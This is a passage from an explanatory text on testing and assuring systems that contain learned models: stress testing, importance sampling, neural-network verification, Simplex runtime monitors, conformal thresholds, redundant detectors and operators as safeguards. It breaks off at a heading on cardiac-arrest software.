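Accident records can also supply tests. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Baidu's self-driving software in typical situations reconstructed from real crashes in China. An adaptive search algorithm covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, far more than random testing did.

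*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) reports a simulated driving test of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The test had 14 parts, and a single collision in any part meant failing that part. Autoware passed six. It never hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of the cases where they crossed elsewhere.

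The Michigan test covers types of crash that make up 63% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, so it leaves out more than a third. The researchers could add more parts to it, but only for hazards that someone has thought of.

### Fault injection

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. A tester can freeze a gauge's reading, cut the power to a sensor or smear mud on a camera lens. Rabanser and colleagues did something similar when they made agents' tools fail at random. If a tester at Buncefield had frozen the gauge's reading during a supervised filling, none of the three level alarms would have sounded, which would have shown that they all depended on the gauge.

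Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test. A system with 20 parts that can each fail in one way has 20 single faults, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers can start with combinations that could share a cause, such as the failure of two sensors on the same power supply.

Fault injection shows whether a system copes with a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. *Probabilistic model checking* can take that frequency into account. Engineers describe the system as a set of states, such as "sensor working" and "sensor failed", and give a probability or rate for each change of state. A program then calculates the chance of reaching a dangerous state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes its use on two designs for an airbag system, where it identified the precise causes of safety violations. The result is only as accurate as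 the figures the engineers supply, and they rarely have a reliable figure for how often a learned model makes mistakes in unusual conditions.

### Adaptive stress testing

In *adaptive stress testing*, a program searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. The tester needs a simulator with random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or other people's actions, and an estimate of how likely each one is. The program chooses the disturbances at every step of a simulated event, receives a score and uses it to make better choices in the next attempt. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a score of this form:

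score = bonus if the system fails − closest distance to a failure if it doesn't + sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all steps

Near misses lose fewer points, so the program can detect when it is getting closer to a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the score favours likely events. A failure that needs two independent disturbances, each with a 1 in 10 chance, has a probability of 1 in 100, so it scores higher than a failure that needs one disturbance with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Without the logarithms, the program might return only freak accidents, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment.

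The researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complex to control directly, so the testing program chose only the starting values for the simulator's random number generators. The method can therefore test software whose inner workings the tester can't examine.

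The program found a near-collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision and then searched for a failure, so the 18% rate does not apply to real encounters. In ordinary simulations of many encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with the system it was due to replace.

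For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. A tester can roughly estimate how much a search misses by planting known faults in the system. If the search finds nine out of ten, finding no further failures is reassuring, but only about faults that are as easy to find as the planted ones. A search also doesn't give a failure rate, because the 598 passes that support a limit of one failure in 200 have to come from real operating conditions, not from conditions generated by the search.

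A search also covers only the disturbances the tester includes. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes a program that learned to disable a simulated car's perception with dense fog, which made the car stop in the middle of driving. The program could find this failure only because fog was one of the settings it could change.

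### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a system fails by testing rare conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Each test result gets a weight:

weight = real probability of the condition / its probability in the tests

estimated failure probability = sum of the weights of all failed tests / number of tests

Suppose a tester stages 1,000 overfills, half of them with ice on the sensor, although ice affects only 2% of real overfills.

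| Condition | Real share | Tests | Misses | Weight of each miss | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 2% | 500 | 100 | 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 | 4 |
| No ice | 98% | 500 | 1 | 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 | 1.96 |

The model missed 101 of the 1,000 overfills, but the weighted total of those misses is 5.96. Its estimated probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore 0.00596, or about one in 168, slightly above a limit of one in 200. A thousand random tests would have included only about 20 with ice, so the estimated miss rate for icy sensors would have been much less precise.

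This test's weak point is the single miss without ice, which counts 49 times as much as a miss with ice. A second miss without ice would raise the estimate by a third, so the tester should run more tests without ice before relying on the result.

A wrong estimate of how often ice occurs distorts the result more. If ice really affects 10% of overfills, the same test results give a PFD of 0.0218, or one in 46. If it affects only 0.5%, the PFD is about 0.003 and the model meets the limit. More tests can't correct this error, because the wrong frequency goes into every weight. Weighting also can't make up for a condition that the tests leave out.

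### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to simulated traffic. They trained the cars around a self-driving car to drive like humans most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. They then weighted each crash by how likely those manoeuvres are in real traffic.

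On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6 million in natural traffic. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers report that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, depending on the experiment.

They also tried another way of training the surrounding cars. The number of crashes rose during training, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. A tester who compared the two methods by the number of crashes during training would have chosen the wrong one.

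In a 2026 study, Liu and colleagues from the same Michigan group applied this approach to Autoware in a simulated test town with junctions and roundabouts. They estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown failures, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. Accelerated testing is most useful for cars that are already about as safe as human drivers, because ordinary simulation would soon reveal the problem with a car that crashes every 330 miles.

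The method uses an approximate model to identify dangerous manoeuvres, and that model can be wrong. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) reduces the effect of such errors by mixing the model's choices with natural driving behaviour, so a manoeuvre that the model wrongly rates as harmless can still occur in the tests.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is about as dangerous as real traffic, but not that the simulator reproduces how a car skids or how low sun affects its cameras. Liu and colleagues accept that simulations often fail to capture physical effects. Similarly, NIST's fire simulator had the wrong burning rate for bedroom mattresses.

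### Proving properties of a neural network

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. A standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Their five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

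One property requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed. Researchers have proved that this property holds for most of the 45 networks.

A much smaller network can illustrate how such a proof works. Suppose it has one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and two neurons with these outputs:

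a = max(0, x − 0.5)

b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The property to prove is that a + b never exceeds 0.8. Each neuron can output at most 0.5, so a verification tool first calculates an upper limit of 1, which isn't low enough. The tool then splits the range of x at 0.5. In the lower half, including 0.5 itself, a is 0, and in the upper half b is 0, so the sum is at most 0.5 in both. The property therefore holds for every x from 0 to 1, although the tool tested no individual values.

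Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so splitting on 300 of them can produce up to 2^300 combinations, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools depend on ruling out huge groups of combinations at once.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how well current tools do this. The ACAS Xu part of the competition had 186 problems, each to determine whether a particular network had a particular property. Early attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three of the seven tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found inputs that violated it, which gives developers a specific failure to investigate.

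Image models are harder to verify. The best tool answered only 62.5% of the questions about two small vision transformers, a modern type of image network. Each network had fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have billions. The questions were about whether the network's answer could change if every pixel value shifted by up to 1/255 of its full range. The tool's developers wrote these questions and left out those that simpler methods could easily answer. Size isn't the only obstacle, since the same tool answered all 18 questions about a network with 138 million adjustable numbers, though some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change.

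The tools can be wrong. In one set of 50 questions, every property was false, but one tool reported proving 12 of them and another reported proving 18. Some violations appeared on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Until then, an owner who relies on a proof would be wise to confirm it with a second tool.

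### What a proof covers

Engineers can state the ACAS Xu properties exactly because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can specify which combinations of pixels show smoke or a person in danger, so nobody can prove that a camera model always recognises either. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, usually that small changes to a particular image don't change the model's answer. One set of questions in the 2025 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a camera moves on a windy mountaintop.

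Some researchers use an image generator to describe a wider range of scenes. In one example from the competition, the generator draws a car at a chosen distance, and the property to be proved is that a second network estimates this distance correctly. A tool can prove this for a continuous range of distances, but only for images the generator can produce, so the proof doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws it.

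Even an exact property of ACAS Xu covers only the network's output. The aircraft could still collide if a sensor gives the wrong distance or it turns too late. Several near-collisions in the ACAS X stress tests involved a pilot's delayed reaction, which a proof about the advice at one moment would not reveal.

Proofs are most useful for models with few inputs and a clear rule to follow. An engineer might prove that a learned controller never opens a tank's inlet valve when the level reading is above 95%. The proof would be stronger evidence about the controller than any number of random tests, but the tank could still overflow if the gauge stuck at 60%.

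### Probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistic robustness* is a compromise between testing individual inputs and proving that no failure exists. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for a single input as

probabilistic robustness = the share of random small changes to the input that leave the model's answer unchanged

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 copies of a smoke image, each with a random change in brightness and camera angle. If the model's answer switches to "no smoke" for 20 of them, its estimated robustness for that image is 99.8%. Any one of those 20 would be enough for the model to fail a worst-case test.

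Zhao argues that worst-case tests suit systems under deliberate attack, since an attacker will look for the one change that makes the system fail. For accidental changes, Zhao considers it enough to keep the share of failures below an acceptable limit. This is reasonable if each image changes independently. But a scratch on a lens affects every image from that camera, so a change that is rare across all cameras can disable one of them completely.

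If failures are very rare, testers can estimate their frequency in stages. They make random changes to an image, keep the tenth of the results that come closest to changing the model's answer, make further random changes to those, and repeat. If it takes six stages to reach a failure, the estimated probability that a random change causes one is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This takes far fewer tests than waiting for a failure to occur by chance.

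A high score shows only that the answer is stable. A model that labels an image of smoke "no smoke" and gives the same label to every copy is 100% robust by this definition. The score also depends on which random changes the tester chooses. Brightness and angle are easy to vary, but steam and soot are much harder to imitate realistically.

An engineer who wants a PFD for a smoke detector also has to average over the images it will receive in use, weighting each kind by how often it occurs, and count wrong answers as well as unstable ones. The engineer then has to include the detector's failure rate in an analysis of the whole system, including any backup and the people who respond to alarms. Zhao considers it an open research question how to do this rigorously.

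## Designing a dependable system around a fallible model

Engineers have long built dependable systems from parts they don't fully trust. They limit what such a part can do, monitor it for signs of failure, and keep a simpler backup ready to take over. Treating a learned model the same way greatly reduces how much anyone has to prove about the model itself.

A physical limit is often the cheapest protection. If a learned controller doses a chemical through a pipe too narrow to carry a dangerous amount, no error in the model can cause an overdose. Designers can sometimes change the whole plan to make such a limit possible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track, so it doesn't need a sophisticated learned model to recognise other traffic. They also describe a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside permitted airspace. Conventional navigation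 equipment can check its position and steer it back, whatever the learned controller does.

### A simple controller in reserve

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and triggers a fallback. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the late 1990s, includes such a monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the architecture's parts as a high-performance controller that may be too complex to verify, a backup controller, a monitor that watches a safety boundary, and a switch.

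Suppose a reactor normally runs at 180 °C and its vessel can burst above 240 °C. Once a second, a learned controller chooses a cooling-water flow that keeps the yield high. Before the setting reaches the valve, the monitor compares the reactor's temperature with a limit of 202 °C. If the temperature is below the limit, the setting goes through. Otherwise, the switch disconnects the learned controller, and the backup opens the cooling valve fully and stops the feed. This wastes product, but the backup is simple enough for engineers to verify.

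The switch can reconnect the learned controller after a shutoff. The robot design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does this once the robot is safe and stable. For the reactor, the switch might wait until the temperature has stayed below 185 °C for ten minutes. The gap between 185 and 202 °C stops the two controllers from swapping control every few seconds.

Engineers certify the backup and the switching logic in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, and can leave the learned controller uncertified. If the owner later retrains that controller, the evidence about the monitor and backup still holds, although a worse controller would trigger the backup more often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems with learned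 parts because no amount of testing and proof before release can guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its designers expected. In a plant, the separate safety instrumented system would remain as a further layer of protection.

### Where to put the boundary

The reactor's limit is 202 °C because of what the backup can do. The reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, and above 210 °C even full cooling can't bring the temperature down. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term *recoverable* for states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The reactor is recoverable up to 210 °C, although the vessel would survive another 30 degrees. The monitor has to switch early enough to allow for delays and errors:

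switching temperature = highest recoverable temperature − fastest rise × (time between checks + time for the backup to take effect) − largest sensor error

If the temperature can rise by 1 °C a second, the monitor checks once a second, the cooling takes five seconds to work and the sensor can read 2 °C too low, the limit is 210 − 1 × (1 + 5) − 2 = 202 °C.

A monitor set to switch to the backup at 215 °C would not protect the vessel, even if every part worked as specified. The vessel would be intact when the backup took over, but the temperature would keep rising until the vessel burst.

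The limit can also be wrong because a figure used to calculate it is wrong. If an impurity made the temperature rise by 3 °C a second, the reactor could reach 222 °C before the cooling took effect. Similarly, at Buncefield, the flow in one pipeline rose unnoticed from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. For a tank fed by that pipeline alone, a margin based on the lower flow would have left 39% less time than planned.

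Switching too early is safe, but the owner then gains little from the learned controller. With a limit of 185 °C, for example, the backup might run the reactor for much of the day. The more engineers can prove about the backup, the more freedom they can give the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several backup controllers. While the robot is in use, the system calculates where those controllers can keep it safe in the current conditions. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

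Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can even use a backup they have not verified in advance, if a program checks its plans during use. The system follows a new plan only if the check shows it to be safe, and otherwise returns to the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, despite occasionally giving unsafe commands. A proof like this depends on an accurate description of how the aircraft move.

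### Monitors that share the model's mistakes

The reactor's monitor needs only a thermometer, ideally its own. A monitor for a camera system is harder to build. Suppose a robot arm may move only if nobody is within two metres. If the monitor relies on the same learned model as the robot to locate people, it will also fail to detect anyone the model misses.

A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how later checks can fail when a system misperceives its surroundings. An Uber self-driving car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how its software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that compared the car's route with her predicted path would have had no reliable prediction to use.

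A simpler monitor could ignore what an object is and brake for anything solid close ahead. Engineers can check it thoroughly, but it brakes late and hard, sometimes for something as harmless as a cardboard box, and it doesn't protect against every kind of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second learned system that reacts earlier and more gently. The simple monitor then rarely has to act, which makes its crudeness tolerable, but the safety argument still depends on the simple monitor.

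### Recognising when a model may be wrong

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor and try them on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

| What the monitor checks | Example for a smoke camera | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Whether conditions are within those the designers specified | Light level, wind speed, lens temperature | Errors in permitted conditions |
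| Whether the input resembles the training data | An image unlike any in training | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Whether the model is likely to be wrong on this input | Internal signals that usually accompany a miss | Errors that leave no such signals |

Dario and colleagues cite research showing that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough. A model can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on ordinary ones. Relying on the model's confidence scores is not enough either. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for laser-based object detectors, explains that a missed object may produce no detection, and therefore no low confidence score to act on.

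In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how many errors such monitors let through. They used a common object detector, YOLOv8, to find people in everyday photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose image model and rejects a photograph if the two don't match. They set the monitor to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone.

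Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%, so it still missed nearly one person in six without warning. In accepted photographs of rain, snow and fog, it missed 28.6% of the people. Three older monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs barely helped, because the detector found only about 65% of the people in the ordinary photographs they accepted.

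Everyday photographs contain many distant or half-hidden people who would be in no danger from a machine, so a camera above a press could do much better. Still, a function that missed 15.5% of people would not meet even SIL 1. This monitor is a large improvement on the older ones, but an owner could not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the detector was right.

With more monitors, the system rejects more good images. If three monitors each independently reject 5% of good images, together they reject about 14%, and the plant spends more time on its fallback.

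### Abstaining

A model *abstains* when it gives no answer and leaves the decision to a fallback, such as a second sensor or a person. The simplest method is to set a minimum confidence below which the model abstains. Abstaining makes a system safer only if the fallback is better than the model's guess. A smoke camera that takes one image a minute and abstains on 2% of them would need the fallback about 29 times a day. This may be acceptable if a second sensor can settle most of those cases, but sending them all to a person creates other problems.

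The owner also needs a way to choose the threshold. *Conformal risk control* sets it from labelled examples and gives a mathematical guarantee about the average loss. Here the loss is 1 if the system misses a danger and 0 if it doesn't, and the examples are dangerous situations in which the model never trained. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, express the guarantee as

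E[L(n+1)] ≤ α

Here n is the number of examples used to set the threshold, L(n+1) is the loss on the next case, E means the average, and α is the limit the owner chose. In words, the chance of missing the next danger is at most α, averaged over both the examples the owner might have collected and the dangers that might come next.

For misses, the method chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies

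(misses among the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 conservatively counts the next danger as a miss. Suppose the owner has records of 999 overfills and wants to miss at most 5%. The threshold can allow up to 49 misses in those records, because (49 + 1) / 1,000 = 5%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model gets a threshold at which it sounds the alarm more often. The guarantee does not limit false alarms.

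Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They set α at 10% and used 1,000 images to choose the threshold. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% of the polyp area on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded the 10% limit in many individual trials.

#### What the average hides

The guarantee holds only if the next case could equally well have been any one of the examples. It also covers only the average miss rate over all conditions. Suppose 20 of the 999 overfills happened with ice on the sensor. The system could miss all 20, plus 29 of the other 979, and still meet the 5% limit. In a cold spell when half of all overfills involve ice, it would miss about 51% of them overall.

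The owner could set a separate threshold for icy conditions if another instrument detects ice. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples of overfills in icy conditions, and a limit of one in 200 requires at least 199. If only 2% of overfills involve ice, the owner would have to record about 10,000 overfills to get 199 icy ones, or else stage overfills in icy conditions.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. That is why 199 examples are enough for a limit of one in 200, while showing the same limit with 95% confidence takes 598 tests. If many owners each set a threshold that just caught all of their 199 examples, their systems would miss one danger in 200 on average, but about 37% of the systems would miss more than that. An owner with a single tank needs assurance about the system on that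 tank, so the 598-test standard is more appropriate.

The original method also requires that making the system more cautious never increases the loss. This holds if the loss counts only misses, but not if it also counts false alarms, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some of these cases, provided the result is stable, which roughly means that adding one more example would hardly change it.

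Conformal risk control is therefore a good way to choose a threshold for a common task with plenty of representative data, but it provides much weaker support for claims about rare dangers.

### Two detectors instead of one

If one detector misses 5 dangers in 100, the owner can add a second. When the misses are independent, two such detectors both miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dangers. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as smoke or a power cut, the calculation changes:

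joint misses = shared misses + (remaining misses of each detector)²

This gives 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7 in 100. The pair fails about one-seventh as often as one detector, but nearly three times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Shared causes of misses matter more as the detectors improve. If each detector missed 5 dangers in 1,000, an independent pair would miss one in 40,000. If a tenth of the misses were shared, the pair would miss about one in 1,900. Adding more detectors with the same weakness could not reduce misses by more than a factor of ten compared with a single detector.

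#### Do separate developers make the same mistakes?

*N-version programming* applies redundancy to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show a missile threat. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

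Twenty-three of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult geometry. For example, several students forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on their order.

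Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already stated the main limits in the original paper. The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by inexperienced programmers, and it showed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

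Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to agents from five suppliers, which used 23 underlying models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million tests, whereas 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or particularly hard.

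Voting still made the software about three times more reliable. A single version failed 387 times per million tests on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed 131 times. Most of the possible groups of three had no failures. If the versions had failed independently, a majority vote of three would have averaged less than one failure per million tests, an improvement of several hundred times.

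Those agents wrote conventional programs, which is different from using AI models as detectors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' own answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models would miss the same danger. They still give reason to doubt that buying models from two suppliers makes their failures independent.

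Combining different sensors is more promising than combining different models. Smoke that blinds a camera doesn't stop a heat detector from working, though a power cut can disable both. The owner can also test the pair as a single device, without assuming that the two sensors fail independently. If 299 realistic tests produce no joint miss, the owner can be 95% confident that the pair misses fewer than one danger in 100. Such testing is impossible for much stricter targets, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

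#### Which alarms to act on

With two detectors, the owner has to decide what happens when the detectors disagree. Suppose each one misses 5 in 100 dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 in 100 safe situations, and that their false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Misses per 100 dangers, independent | Misses per 100 dangers, a tenth shared | False alarms per 100 safe situations |
|---|---|---|---|
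| One detector | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Alarm if either detects danger | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.99 |
| Alarm if both detect danger | 9.75 | 9.3 | 0.01 |
| Alarm if two of three detect danger | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.03 |

Requiring both detectors to agree nearly doubles the misses. It can still be the right choice where a false alarm is dangerous, for example if the alarm floods a staffed room with suffocating extinguishing gas. If the alarm only closes a tank's inlet valve, it is better to act when either detector triggers. A third detector reduces both kinds of error, at extra cost.

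A system can also treat disagreement between programs as a fault. Knight and Leveson describe two separate programs that controlled railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden. If their results differed, the signals turned red. This protects against any mistake that only one program makes, and it works because a stopped train is usually safe.

### When there is no safe state

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to let it keep flying. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that help the aircraft fly slowly. If the programs' outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew used well-practised backup procedures that were worse than normal operation but still allowed a safe flight and landing.

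Most plants are closer to the railway. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear power stations with three levels of control. The ordinary control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes if the reactor moves outside its normal range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. A shutdown may not remove all the danger, because a reactor needs cooling for a long time afterwards.

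A fire crew inside a burning house has no equivalent of a shutdown. If its flashover warning device fails, staying could kill the crew, but the way out may also be dangerous, and a person trapped upstairs could die without the crew's help.

A monitor that detects when a model is unreliable helps more if there is a safe fallback, such as shutting down. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model and its monitor face 100 dangerous events. The model responds correctly to 60, the monitor reports that the model is unreliable in 30, and the other 10 pass without any sign of trouble. A plant can shut down in the 30 flagged events, so it handles 90 safely. A fire crew gets 60 timely warnings but has to rely on its own judgement in the 30 flagged events. If crews recognise half of all flashovers unaided, they escape 15 of those 30. If the lack of a warning makes them less watchful in the last 10,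 so that they recognise only four instead of five, they escape 79 of the 100 events in total.

Improving the monitor therefore helps a plant more than a fire crew. If the monitor reports one more silent failure, the plant avoids one more accident, but the crew's chance of getting out of that fire rises only from 40% to 50%. The crew gains more from a model that gives more correct warnings or from a better fallback.

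The crew also needs to stay in a recoverable state. If the commander relies on a device that warns 30 seconds before flashover, the crew has to stay within about 9 metres of an exit, the distance it can crawl in that time. A crew that goes further in needs protection that doesn't depend on the warning.

The device should also make its own failures obvious. It could send the crew a regular signal while it is working, so that a missing signal indicates a fault. It also needs separate messages for "no flashover expected" and "no reliable prediction". For NIST's models, two simple checks could trigger the second message. One would count the heat detectors still working near the fire, and the other would compare how fast the temperature is rising with the fastest rise in the training data. The second check could have flagged the real bedroom fires that P-Flash missed, because those fires heated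 up much faster than its simulated ones.

The fire service has to decide in advance what a crew does when it gets no reliable prediction. If nobody else is in the building, the rule could be to leave at once. If someone is known to be trapped, the crew might keep searching and watch for signs of flashover itself, as it would without the device. In either case, the commander has to arrange a clear exit, a hose line with water in it and a second crew ready outside before the first crew goes in, because there may be no time to arrange them after the device fails.

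## People as the safeguard

A fire crew whose flashover warning device stops working has to rely on its own judgement. Designers of many other systems also count on a person to notice when a machine is wrong. This arrangement is often called a *human in the loop*, and how well it works depends on the person's situation as much as on the person.

### What a person needs to catch an error

To catch a machine's error, a person needs enough time to act, information from another source, the skill to interpret it, the authority to overrule the machine and a reason to doubt it. If any one of these is missing, the error can get through. At Buncefield, the supervisors had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing, but without a second reading they had no reason to doubt the gauge.

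| | Firefighter inside a building | Control-room operator | Emergency-call handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Perhaps 30 seconds | Seconds to hours, depending on the fault | A minute or two |
| Independent information | Signs such as flames on the ceiling, which smoke can hide | Other instruments, if they don't share the fault | The caller's answers |
| Skill | Takes years to learn | Fades if automation does the work | Practised on every shift |
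| Authority | Can usually leave, but may have to abandon a search | Depends on the company's rules | Can send an ambulance |
| Reason to doubt | None if the device is silent and smoke hides the signs | Readings that disagree | Answers that don't fit the software's output |

Firefighters are in the weakest position because they have no time to check whether a warning is right and often cannot tell when one is missing. An operator's position varies from plant to plant. At Yokkaichi, operators who were uneasy about the learned controller phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. A clear rule would have avoided that delay. Call handlers meet all the conditions fairly well, so emergency calls are a good place to test whether a person and a model work better together.

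### Hard cases for people out of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can make an operator's job harder. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks that no one knows how to automate. In a process plant, these often include dealing with faults. The operators also lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

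An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching the automation, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. They also have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state when they take over. Those who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time. The automation may have hidden the fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly blocks, for example, a controller can keep the temperature steady by opening the valve further, until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb.

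Telling operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The first operators of automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would never learn that skill. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

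Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies and does not measure how much skill people lose. Even if they do lose skill, automation can still be safer overall. Suppose operators deal with ten serious upsets a year by hand and mishandle one in 20, or one every two years. If automation leaves them only one upset every five years and they mishandle half, they mishandle one every ten years. Regular practice could reduce this further.

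### Software that listens for cardiac arrests

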